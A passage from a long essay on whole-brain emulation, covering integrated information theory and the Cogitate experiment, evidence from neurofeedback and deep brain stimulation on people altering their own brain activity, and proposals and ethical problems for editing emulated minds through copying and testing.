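The neurons in the 2024 fly model are an example of this. They can't fire again for about two milliseconds after a spike. If we describe each neuron only by whether it is firing in the current millisecond, two silent neurons look the same, although one may have fired a millisecond ago and still be unable to respond. The theory requires researchers to compare every possible description of a system, including incomplete ones like this, for which the formula gives no definite answer. Adding the time since the last spike to the description therefore doesn't solve the problem.

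Voltages are a further problem because they vary continuously, but the calculation needs a list of separate states. Barrett and colleagues don't know whether the theory's supporters can repair the formula. Until they do, the claim that brains have a high Φ and computers a low one rests on small networks like Findlay's, in which the units are indivisible and have no memory of earlier states.

The theory's best practical success is the perturbational complexity index, which researchers have proposed trying on disconnected hemispheres. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking, as the theory predicts. Barrett and colleagues call it a proxy for Φ, much as a country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living. It reflects at most two of the theory's requirements, and other theories can also explain its success. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish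 a weak version of the theory, in which integration accompanies consciousness in brains, from a strong version, in which consciousness is integrated causal power wherever it occurs. The evidence from sleep and anaesthesia supports only the weak version, but the theory's conclusion about emulation depends on the strong one.

### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and how they would interpret the results. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time (Ferrante and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

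Integrated information theory did well on two predictions. Activity at the back of the cortex showed what people were seeing, and some of it lasted as long as the image did. But the theory also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised while the person saw the image, and the team did not find this. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but the team mostly did not find that either. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) says the results challenge core assumptions of both theories.

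The missing synchrony is awkward for the theory because synchrony was the prediction most closely tied to integration. Supporters can say that the recordings weren't sensitive enough or that synchrony is a poor measure of causal power, so the result doesn't refute the theory. The successful predictions don't establish much either, because a functionalist could accept that consciousness depends on the back of the cortex and still expect an emulation of that region to be conscious.

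In 2023, after the first results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes that year as a low point in a sometimes acrimonious debate. "Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory whose supporters agreed to a public test, part of which it failed. But the experiment tested where and when activity occurs in human brains, and didn't calculate Φ or compare different kinds of hardware, so it doesn't directly support the claim that moving an emulated person to an ordinary computer would end their experience.

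## People who change their own brain activity

Living people can already change their own brain activity on purpose, and their abilities are a useful standard for judging what an emulated person could do. Some learn to raise or lower a signal recorded from their brain. Others have an implanted electrode that alters a circuit directly, which they can turn up themselves or ask a doctor to turn up. In each case we can ask separately whether they intended the change, understood its mechanism and felt it happen.

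### How neurofeedback works

In neurofeedback, a person watches a live measure of their own brain activity and tries to change it. A typical session goes like this:

1. Electrodes or a brain scanner measure activity.
2. A computer reduces the recording to a single number, such as the strength of one rhythm in the EEG.
3. A screen shows the number as something simple, such as the size of a circle.
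4. The person tries to make the circle grow. If it does, they get a reward, which may be money or just the sight of the circle growing.
5. The cycle repeats, and whatever the person was doing when the circle grew becomes more likely.
6. In careful studies, the researchers then take the display away and check whether the person can still produce the change.

The fifth step is operant conditioning, the process by which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The learner doesn't need to know what they are doing right. The review *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* credits the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz and his collaborators with establishing the method for single neurons. They rewarded monkeys whenever a chosen neuron in the motor cortex fired faster, and the monkeys learned to control its firing rate.

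### Steering single neurons

People can also change their own brain activity. *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (Cerf, Koch and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment with 12 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes deep in their brains to help doctors find where their seizures began. According to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, Cerf asked each patient about their interests and then showed them around 100 pictures of things they cared about. For each patient, he chose four neurons that each fired strongly at one particular picture. These neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory.

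The patient then saw two of the pictures overlaid, for example Bill Clinton and George Bush at 50% each, and had to make Clinton clearer. As the Clinton neuron fired more and the Bush neuron less, Clinton became clearer and Bush faded. Patients succeeded in about 70% of trials, often at the first attempt. Some could recover even when the wrong picture made up 90% of the image.

Cerf had picked the neurons because they responded to those pictures, so a patient only had to think about Clinton, which takes no knowledge of neurons. The more surprising result is that the neurons could follow the patient's thoughts even when these conflicted with what the patient was seeing.

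Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, made the task harder. Their 11 participants were also epilepsy patients, but the team picked a neuron without finding out what it responded to. Its firing rate moved a red square up and down a screen, and the patient had to hold the square above a line for half a second. The team gave no advice on how, partly because earlier research suggested that people who report no particular strategy do better.

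Patients learned in 10 of the 17 sessions, meaning that the neuron's average or peak firing rate rose over the session. Two patients learned with one neuron but not with another. The study had no comparison with false feedback, so some of these rises might have happened anyway. But in the successful sessions the chosen neuron also fired less in step with its neighbours, which is hard to explain as a general increase in activity.

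### Learning to see better without knowing it

In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues trained people to produce a pattern of brain activity without telling them what the pattern was. Ten volunteers first looked at striped patches tilted at 10, 70 or 130 degrees while a scanner recorded activity in the early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The team then used each person's recordings to build a decoder, a program that estimates from brain activity which tilt that person is seeing.

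The decoder is a form of logistic regression. It gives each tilt k a score, which is a weighted sum of the activity x in many small blocks of tissue, and turns the scores into probabilities:

s_k = b_k + Σ w_ki x_i,  p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

The weights w and the constants b come from the first recordings. If all three scores are equal, each tilt has a probability of 0.33. If the first score is 1 and the others are 0, the first tilt's probability is 2.72 / 4.72, or 0.58.

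The team randomly assigned each volunteer one target tilt and kept it secret. During five or ten days of training, the volunteers lay in the scanner with no stripes to look at, and the researchers told them to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to make a green disc grow. The disc's size depended on the decoder's probability for the target tilt, and a larger average size earned a bigger bonus. The volunteers began at chance but produced the target pattern more often than chance within the first day.

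Afterwards they were better at recognising the target tilt in noisy images, though the gain was clear at only one level of noise. They did not improve on the other two tilts. Those who produced the target pattern more over the whole training tended to improve more (correlation 0.87), and six people who took only the tests did not improve. When the researchers asked the volunteers what the disc had measured, nobody gave a nearly correct answer. Even after being told that it was one of the three tilts, they did no better than chance at guessing which one.

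Ten people is a small sample, but the other two tilts act as a control within each person, so a general effect of practice or motivation is unlikely. Shibata and colleagues think the training altered the early visual cortex. Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, argues instead that the visual cortex could have stayed the same while the volunteers got better at making decisions from its signals. Hebbian plasticity strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, so repeating the target pattern might have strengthened its links to the decision it supports. The volunteers were not aware of any change.

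### Trials with sham feedback

Practitioners also offer neurofeedback as a treatment. To test whether the feedback itself helps, researchers compare it with sham feedback, which looks the same but doesn't follow the signal the person is trying to change. The sham feedback might come from a recording of someone else's brain activity. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff know who is getting the real feedback.

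Schabus, Griessenberger and colleagues (2017) ran such a trial on 25 people with insomnia, in *Better than sham*. Each had 12 sessions of real feedback and 12 of sham. The real feedback rewarded a 12 to 15 Hz rhythm over the brain areas for touch and movement, which earlier studies had linked to better sleep. Participants' complaints about their sleep fell by about the same amount after either kind. Recordings over nine nights in the laboratory showed no improvement in sleep itself.

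The participants had learned to strengthen the rhythm during training. *Neurofeedback or Neuroplacebo?*, a commentary on the trial by Thibault, Lifshitz and Raz (2017), points out that this ability was unrelated to whether they felt better. The commentary suggests that neurofeedback may be an unusually strong placebo because it demands effort over many sessions and surrounds people with impressive equipment.

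A newer trial tested whether better training would help. Wang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback*, fitted the target to each child with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They found the frequency at which the child's alpha rhythm peaked and measured

index = power from the peak to 2 Hz above it / power from 6 Hz to 1 Hz below it

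For a child whose rhythm peaked at 9 Hz, the index is the power between 9 and 11 Hz divided by the power between 3 and 8 Hz. Raising the index made an aeroplane fly across the screen. After eight sessions, 21 of the 26 children with real feedback met the team's standard for having learned to change their EEG, compared with 8 of the 22 with sham feedback. Parents in both groups reported fewer symptoms, with no difference between the groups. The children with real feedback did get faster at placing pegs with their weaker hand and at reacting in an attention test. The trial could reliably detect only a fairly large difference in symptoms, around 0.8 of a standard deviation, so it might have missed a modest benefit from real feedback.

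Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD* reports that the improvement in ADHD symptoms is no longer statistically significant when counting only ratings by people who probably didn't know which treatment the patient received. For post-traumatic stress disorder, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* found that EEG training worked better than no treatment or ordinary care, but that two trials of scanner-based training with sham controls showed no improvement. It reported low confidence in both results.

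Even the claim that people learn to control the signal is sometimes wrong. In *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session*, Maaz, Waroquier and colleagues (2026) gave 30 young adults real feedback on their alpha rhythm and 30 others sham feedback. They compared both groups with 32 people from an earlier study who had only watched a circle change size. Alpha power rose in all three groups, and neither real feedback nor trying to control it made any difference. Someone given real feedback would have seen the circle grow over the session and could reasonably have concluded that they were learning to control their alpha rhythm.

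Maaz and colleagues tested only one session and found that other rhythms rose along with alpha. The ADHD trial ran for four weeks and used a ratio, in which a rise across all frequencies would largely cancel out. This may be why it found a difference in the EEG between real and sham feedback. It seems safe to say that some people can learn to change some signals, but a rise in the displayed signal is poor evidence that any particular person has done so.

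### Explaining one's own behaviour

The insomnia patients knew that they felt better, but any who credited the trained rhythm were mistaken. People often make this kind of mistake outside the laboratory too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

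Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation infer a plausible cause from general beliefs about why people do things, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual cause. In support, they found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks reinterpret the stockings study. They suggest that shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one if it seemed no worse than the others. If so, position affected only the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said "this pair seemed better" was correctly reporting the immediate reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had already argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately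 if they speak while solving a problem, and that inaccuracies arise when they are asked for explanations afterwards.

Training may also help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) had people choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. In earlier research, most people had failed to notice the swap and had explained a choice they never made. When an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen, people detected the swap 80% of the time. But noticing a swap requires only remembering what you chose and what choosing it was like, so you could notice it and still be wrong about why you preferred the face.

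The criticism therefore weakens the claim that people can't observe their own thinking, but it mostly concerns thoughts that people attend to. Nobody in this debate thinks that people can observe the strength of a synapse or the firing of a particular cell. An accurate emulation would have the same limits.

### Electrodes that patients can influence

Deep brain stimulation doesn't require people to learn which mental act produces the right signal, as neurofeedback does. A surgeon places a thin electrode in a particular part of the brain and connects it to a battery-powered stimulator, usually under the skin of the chest. The stimulator sends electrical pulses, often more than a hundred a second, and a clinician sets their strength from outside the body. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. They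 still don't fully understand why it works.

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. His doctors tried different strengths of stimulation and asked how he felt at each. At four volts he was as happy as he could imagine being, and not anxious. At five the feeling became overwhelming and his anxiety returned. They settled on three, where his mood was roughly normal. The next day he asked them to turn it up before he went home, because he wanted to feel a little happier over the coming weeks, but they refused.

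In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), Russell Portenoy and colleagues described an American woman who could adjust the current from an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, which grew stronger when she turned up the dial. She came to use it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but she soon demanded it back.

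These are single cases, and doctors publish cases because they are unusual. Most people with stimulators make no such requests. The cases show that stimulation can lead to these requests, but not how often it does.

### Intended, understood and felt

| Who | What they intended | What they understood | What they felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients choosing between two pictures | To bring out one picture | That thinking of it helped | The thought of the picture |
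| Volunteers with the green disc | To enlarge the disc | Nothing about what they were training | Apparently no change in their vision |
| Insomnia patients | To sleep better | The general idea of the training | Better sleep, though recordings showed none |
| The man who wanted to be happier | To improve his mood | That more current would do it | The change in mood |
| The woman with the dial | First pain relief, then pleasure | That turning the dial worked | Pleasure and, at times, alarm at her own behaviour |

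People often intend a change and feel it, but none of these people understood in any detail how it came about. They knew only which action led to which result. That was enough for the man to ask for four volts, but not to choose where the electrode should go or to predict what it would do somewhere else.

Whether an act is intentional also depends on how it is described. The volunteers in the scanner deliberately enlarged a disc and, in doing so, trained themselves to see one tilt better, which they never meant to do. An emulated person who deliberately adjusted a setting because it raised some score could likewise change themselves in ways they didn't intend.

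Most of the cases don't count as self-modification. Bringing out a picture changes what a person is thinking for a few seconds, and recognising a tilt is a skill. Stimulation comes closest, because it changes motivation, which is part of a person's cognitive architecture, and the change lasts as long as the current stays on. But surgeons and engineers made nearly all the decisions, and the patients could influence only the strength of the current. An emulated person who only turned a dial that someone else had designed would be doing what people have already done.

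### Changing the motive that controls the change

When you adjust the heating, the temperature of the room has little effect on which temperature you like, so you turn the dial until you are comfortable and then stop. Stimulating the reward system is different, because it may alter how much the person wants further stimulation. Suppose that s is the current setting and w(s) is the setting the person wants while they are at s. They will keep adjusting until

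w(s) = s

For heating, w is roughly constant. For the German man, it seems to have depended on s. He wanted more at three volts and found five too much, so there was probably a setting in between at which he would have stopped, at least for a while. For the woman with the dial, w(s) was often above s all the way to the top of the range, and she tried to extend the range.

The setting at which a person stops adjusting the stimulation isn't necessarily a good one. If stimulation made someone indifferent to everything, including the stimulation, they would have no wish to turn it up or down. So w(s) would equal s wherever the dial was, whether or not they should stay there.

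The German man's request wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. Wanting to be happier is ordinary, and he had lived with severe anxiety. People who feel better on an antidepressant often want to continue it, and we don't usually dismiss that wish as an effect of the drug. He may have sensibly judged that life was better at four volts, or the current may have made him want more current. He would have felt that he wanted more in either case, and Nisbett and Wilson's work gives little reason to trust his account of why.

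The woman's pleas to her family suggest that motives the stimulation hasn't taken over can offer some protection. She still cared enough about the rest of her life to want someone to stop her. But she couldn't act on that concern for long while she had the dial, so it helped only when another person held the dial for her. If the stimulation had also weakened her concern for her family, she might have stopped asking for help and felt that the problem was over. Neurofeedback is safer in this respect, because practising a pattern in the visual cortex presumably didn't change how much the volunteers in the scanner wanted the money they were working for.

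Another protection is to switch the device off and ask the person then. *Manipulation of mental competence*, by Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004), describes a Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. With stimulation he could move but was manic, and his doctors did not consider him able to decide about his treatment. Without it he thought clearly but was so disabled that he would have needed to live in a nursing home. His doctors turned the stimulation off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on, knowing that he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital.

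His choice is more plausibly his own than one made while manic, because the stimulation wasn't influencing him when he made it. However, this method works only if the earlier state can be restored and is a fair one from which to judge. Without stimulation he was severely disabled, which gave him a strong reason to want it back on. Once it was on, he could not reconsider from his unstimulated state unless someone else switched it off again.

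## Proposals for editing an emulated brain

The people with implanted electrodes could turn a current up or down, but surgeons had chosen where it went. An emulated person might be able to adjust far more, because every connection strength in their brain would be a number in a computer's memory. So far there are only proposals, mostly from philosophers and futurists, who disagree about how useful this access would be.

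### What running as software adds

Koene (2011), a neuroscientist at Carboncopies, considers access to the mind's operations one of the main attractions of emulation. He calls emulation the most conservative way to free a mind from biology, since it only re-implements what the brain already does. But he expects researchers to attempt "gradual and tentative modifications" once they can reach every operation behind a mind's functions.

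Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that a program could replace every neuron of one type in an emulated brain with a different version from a library. It could do this in only one brain region, and switch back when the person's needs changed. Nothing like this is possible in a living brain, because no instrument can set millions of chosen synapses to new strengths.

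An operator could also stop the program between two steps, save its state and restart it later. If an edit went wrong, loading the saved state would undo it completely. Stopping a drug doesn't do that, because the patient's brain has changed in the meantime. However, the emulated person would lose everything that had happened since the save. Some people may also object to the pause itself. IEET's *Substrate Independence 101* notes that sending a mind somewhere as a signal, as characters in Greg Egan's fiction do, would mean pausing all its processes. Anyone who thinks that a person survives only as an unbroken process would also worry about pausing for an edit.

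Copying provides a control group, because the operator could edit one copy, leave another alone and give both the same experiences. However, brain circuits can behave chaotically, so even a trivial edit would eventually make the two copies diverge. A reliable comparison would therefore need many edited and unedited copies.

The last advantage is speed. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calculates that a mind running just 10% faster than ours would gain more than a month every year. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that digital minds would have components ten million times faster than ours. But fast components don't guarantee a fast emulation, and the human-sized network that Schons describes ran 120 times slower than real time.

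Adding processors helps only with work that they can share. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, in which f is the fraction of the work that can be shared and n is the number of processors:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If f, the fraction of the work that can be done in parallel, is 0.9, a thousand processors make the program only 9.9 times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Brains do most of their work in parallel, so f could be close to 1. But the processors would still have to exchange spikes at every step, which also takes time.

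### How much an editor would have to know

| Edit | Example | What the editor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the simulated body's signals | A slower heartbeat | How the body affects mood and behaviour |
| Changing a neuromodulator's effect | More dopamine in one region | What dopamine does in that region |
| Adding neurons | A larger area of cortex | How to connect them usefully |
| Rewriting a memory | Removing one conversation | Which synapses store it, and what else they store |
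| Redesigning reasoning | A new way of checking arguments | How neurons produce reasoning |

The first of these edits changes the simulated heart, not the brain. When Hsueh and colleagues made mice's hearts race, the mice became more cautious in risky situations, so preventing a simulated heart from racing might make an anxious person bolder. If the effect ended as soon as the heart returned to normal, the edit would hardly count as self-modification.

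Sotala suggests that an emulated person could alter their neurons to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic engineering. One good candidate, from Linssen and Koene's paper, is an enzyme called COMT. In the prefrontal cortex, it breaks down dopamine, a chemical that changes how neurons respond. Researchers have linked a common variant of its gene to better working memory. A programmer could slow the simulated enzyme only in that region, whereas a pill spreads through the body. This would work only if the emulation included dopamine, which the 2024 fly model does not. The gain might also be small. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence, but each accounts for a tiny part of the differences between people.

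In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives adding neurons to an area of cortex as an example of an experiment that would be easy in an emulation and very hard in a living brain. But connecting the new neurons would be harder than creating them. A million neurons with 5,000 synapses each would need five billion connection strengths, and nobody would know what values to enter. Young brains solve this problem by growing and pruning connections as they are used. An editor could leave the job to the emulation's own plasticity, if it had enough, but the new cells might disrupt the old ones in the meantime.

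A person could forget the whole of last week by going back to a copy made before it, without anyone needing to know how memory works. Forgetting one conversation and keeping the rest is much harder, because the same synapses help to store many memories. Linssen and Koene say that researchers can't yet, in general, read the meaning of a pattern of spikes. They also warn that if software overlooks some synapses when tracing a scan, the person could lose old memories or remember them wrongly, so it would be easy to damage a memory by accident. Inserting a false memory would take more care, because someone given a memory of a holiday in Lisbon, for example, would also have to forget being at work that week.

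To redesign reasoning, an editor would have to relate the smallest parts of the brain to its most complicated abilities. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) describes intelligence as a system of specialised processes that depend on one another. He arranges them in five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In a brain, neural circuits take the place of code. An emulated person could change any numerical value at that level, but they would want to change how they deliberate.

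Sotala discusses one of Yudkowsky's more ambitious ideas, a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as we see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, someone with a codic cortex would see at once that two differently written programs calculate the same series of numbers. They might notice a programming error as easily as we notice a crack in a plate, and could use this ability to improve their own software. Nobody knows how to build a codic cortex out of neurons.

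Edits that need little knowledge can still have large effects, as they did for the woman who controlled the electrode in her thalamus.

### Could an emulated person become much more intelligent?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He expects most computer programs to be extendible, but says brain emulation is not obviously so. Once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate won't make it more intelligent. He compares this with biological reproduction, where better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies.

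Chalmers thinks that emulated brains could speed up the creation of more intelligent minds. They could run on faster hardware or work together in large clusters, people might find ways to modify them, and studying them might show how thinking works. He treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a faster emulation would have the same ideas sooner. In the part of the essay republished as *Mind Uploading*, he says that people who want to match non-biological systems will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. One way would be to upload themselves and then enhance the upload.

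Whether one improvement could lead to another depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each round of editing makes a person 10% more intelligent, on some agreed scale. After eight rounds, their intelligence would have more than doubled. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%. Nobody has evidence about which pattern emulated brains would follow. Diminishing returns seem more likely at first, since editors would probably find the easiest improvements early.

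Sotala thinks a mind has to understand its own architecture to know which changes make sense. Engineers could design an artificial intelligence to be easy to understand, but nobody designed the brain that way.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated workers, the economist Robin Hanson expects engineers to emulate brains before they understand them. He thinks that only modest tweaks may therefore be possible, at least for a long time. His essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) imagined people learning to model small units of the brain, and so to upload themselves, before they could build human-level artificial intelligence. Engineers who copied a brain this way would be like someone copying a book in a language they can't read. They could make small changes and test whether the changes helped, but they couldn't redesign larger parts of the brain.

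This argument depends on being able to emulate a brain without understanding it. The blog post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* associates Hanson with the view that this is possible, and argues against it. If engineers had to work out how the brain's circuits learn and calculate before an emulation would run properly, they would already know a good deal about how to edit one. Hanson's limit might also be temporary, because researchers could use the emulations to study the brain.

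Yudkowsky's objection is harder to overcome by learning more, because he thinks an evolved brain is poor material for redesign even if you understand it. Evolution built the brain through small changes, each of which had to work with what was already there, and nothing in that process favoured a design that someone could later take apart. In a 2008 essay on the risks of artificial intelligence, he thought it would be easier to build an AI from scratch than to enhance human brains, which he compared to enlarging a bird, step by step, to the size of a Boeing 747 while keeping it alive and able to fly.

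Evolution is also a reason to be suspicious of simple improvements. If slightly more dopamine made people cleverer without any drawbacks, our ancestors would probably have evolved to have it. In a passage in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom similarly thinks that enhancing a brain requires it to be "carefully balanced, tuned, and cultivated" rather than flooded with a chemical. A simulated drug would act on the same balance in an emulated brain.

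Some limits on our ancestors' brains would not apply to an emulation, however. More neurons need more food, and a bigger head makes birth more dangerous, so evolution may have stopped adding neurons when more would still have been useful. Adding neurons to an emulation may therefore be more promising than adjusting its chemistry, even though it takes more knowledge.

The bird comparison is most convincing when applied to redesigning reasoning, where many parts would have to change together. It is less convincing as an argument against small edits, which people already make with medicines. If many small edits succeeded, the result might eventually be very different from a human brain. The opening post of the forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* suggests that beings close to brain emulations would rapidly choose to become something else.

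### Copy, edit, test, keep or revert

An editor who doesn't understand the brain can still proceed by trial and error:

1. Save the person's current state.
2. Start a copy from it and make one change.
3. Run the copy beside unedited ones and test them all.
4. If the edited copy does better and nothing important has got worse, make the same change to the person.
5. Otherwise, stop the copy and try a different change.

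Sotala takes this method from Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) and imagines intensively testing each of thousands or even millions of copies over a long period. The operator could delete those with harmful or useless changes, and nobody would have to know why an edit worked. Sotala also mentions the less experimental approach of proving mathematically that a change leaves a mind's goals intact. This might work for a program with clearly stated goals, but nobody can write down a person's goals precisely enough to prove anything about them.

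Linssen and Koene have collected tests for checking whether an emulation matches the original person, and an editor might use them too. Some measure the network, for example how often neurons fire and whether they fire together too much. Others are psychological tests. The N-back task tests working memory by having people watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter a certain number of steps earlier. The Stroop test measures attention by having people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If the original person was dyslexic, an accurate emulation should be dyslexic too, so a better reading score can mean that the emulation is inaccurate. An editor trying to cure the dyslexia would want the reading score to change and the others to stay the same.

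People improve at such tests with practice. Copying would solve this problem because every copy could take the test for the first time.

In an invented example, an editor tries 1,000 changes, of which 50 help. A test detects 80% of the helpful changes and wrongly passes 5% of the rest, so it accepts 40 helpful changes and about 48 others. Only about 46% of the accepted changes help, even though the test is right about most changes of either kind.

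If b is the fraction of edits that help, d the fraction of those that the test detects, and e the fraction of the others that it wrongly passes, then

share of accepted edits that help = bd / (bd + (1 − b)e)

The editor could then test every accepted edit again, with the same error rates. If the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's, 32 of the 40 helpful edits pass but only two or three of the others do, and the share of accepted edits that are helpful rises to about 93%.

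The tests might instead miss the same problems. Suppose 30 of the edits that the first test wrongly passed will slowly make people colder towards their families, and neither test lasts long enough to detect this change. The second test will pass all 30 too.

| | Helpful edits accepted | Other edits accepted | Share that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One test | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
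| Two independent tests | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Two tests that miss the same 30 slow harms | 32 | 30.9 | 51% |

More tests of the same kind would reject more helpful edits without catching any of the 30 harmful ones. The editor would need a different kind of test, such as letting the copies live for years or asking people who know them well.

The results also depend heavily on how many proposed edits help. If Yudkowsky is right about evolved brains, 50 in 1,000 may be far too high. If only 5 in 1,000 helped, about 7% of accepted edits would be helpful after one test and 56% after two independent tests.

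Edits that help separately might not work together. The 32 helpful edits that pass both tests form 496 pairs, and in some pairs one edit might cancel the other or combine with it to do harm. Linssen and Koene warn that small effects in a brain model can interact strongly. An editor could add the edits one at a time and repeat the tests after each, but the results might depend on the order.

Edits to motivation are especially hard to test, because they can change what the person says about the result. Sotala describes an emulated person who removes their grief over dead friends by giving themselves the delusion that the friends are still alive. The person might not want to correct the delusion afterwards. This is a form of wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to achieve its goals without doing so. The person would pass any test based on whether they said they were satisfied.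 An editor who tried thousands of edits and kept those with the best scores for well-being could easily keep such delusions.

Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) is an early fictional treatment of editing emulated minds. Peer, an emulated man in the novel, has a similar problem. He lets software replace his interests from time to time, and at one stage he is completely devoted to carving thousands of table legs. Each new interest makes him happy, but almost any other would make him just as happy.

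It may be safer to watch what the copies do. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson quotes Shulman's proposal to put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. For example, an editor could tempt a copy to betray a friend, then start again from the saved state so that the next copy suspected nothing. Shulman wants to find out where copies' loyalties lie so that organisations can trust them. The same methods could therefore let an employer choose edits that the employee would never have wanted. Even if the tests work, they don't determine who is entitled to approve an edit.

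Running an edited copy faster would help reveal harms that develop slowly. At 100 times normal speed, a copy could live for five years in about 18 days. But it would have to spend those years in a simulated world, because its living friends and relatives would seem almost motionless. Any damage the edit did to its relationships with them might not show up.

### Failed copies

The method discards failed copies, but a failed copy may be a person in distress. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) raises this objection to experiments with emulations, including attempts to create one. A faulty emulation might be in pain or permanently confused, and might be unable to tell anyone.

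Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals. Roughly, we should judge what people do to an emulated animal as we would if they did it to a real one. The argument for extending this to human copies is at least as strong, since Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious (*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, 2023). Supporters of biological naturalism or integrated information theory could answer that copies on an ordinary computer feel nothing. But an editor would have to be very confident of this. If there were a one in ten chance that the copies were conscious, and 200 of them would suffer if they were, the editor would be taking a one in ten chance of making 200 people suffer.

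If each of the 1,000 copies in the illustration lived for five years, together they would experience 5,000 years, including 4,750 lived by copies whose edit didn't help. Running the copies faster would shorten the editor's wait, but each copy would still experience five years.

Deleting the copies raises a further problem. Deleting a copy that has run for an hour resembles a short spell of amnesia, because an hour of experience is lost and the person it came from carries on. But a copy that has run for five years may have friends and plans that nobody else has, so deleting it is much more like killing someone. The same problem applies to copies with useless edits and to the unedited copies in the control group, which may be perfectly content.

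One safeguard is to pause failed copies and store them. Sandberg points out that with emulations, ending an experience need not mean ending a life. If someone later learned how to repair the edit, they could restart the copy. However, a copy that stays in storage forever is no better off than a deleted one, so storage helps only if somebody has a duty to come back to it.

Consent is another possibility. In the passage that Hanson quotes, Shulman imagines groups of related emulations whose members agree to be deleted after a limited time. Similarly, a person could agree before being copied that the operator may stop any copy that fails, and the copies would remember agreeing. But the edit might change a copy's mind, and a copy that had come to enjoy its altered life could reasonably say that the agreement no longer expressed its wishes. Choosing people who readily consent also carries a risk.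 The abstract of *If Uploads Come First* warns that cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again, and that most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. If operators mainly copied people who didn't mind deletion, after many rounds most emulated people might not mind it, and their consent would be weaker evidence that deletion did them no wrong.

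Linssen and Koene suggest clear legal rules about who is liable if an emulated person suffers damage. They also raise the possibility of setting minimum standards of accuracy and letting emulated people own the hardware they run on. They consider the case of a suffering person who asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. Operators might disagree about whether to allow this. A copy with a badly damaged brain might be unable to ask, so the editor would have to decide in advance which signs of distress should stop the program automatically.

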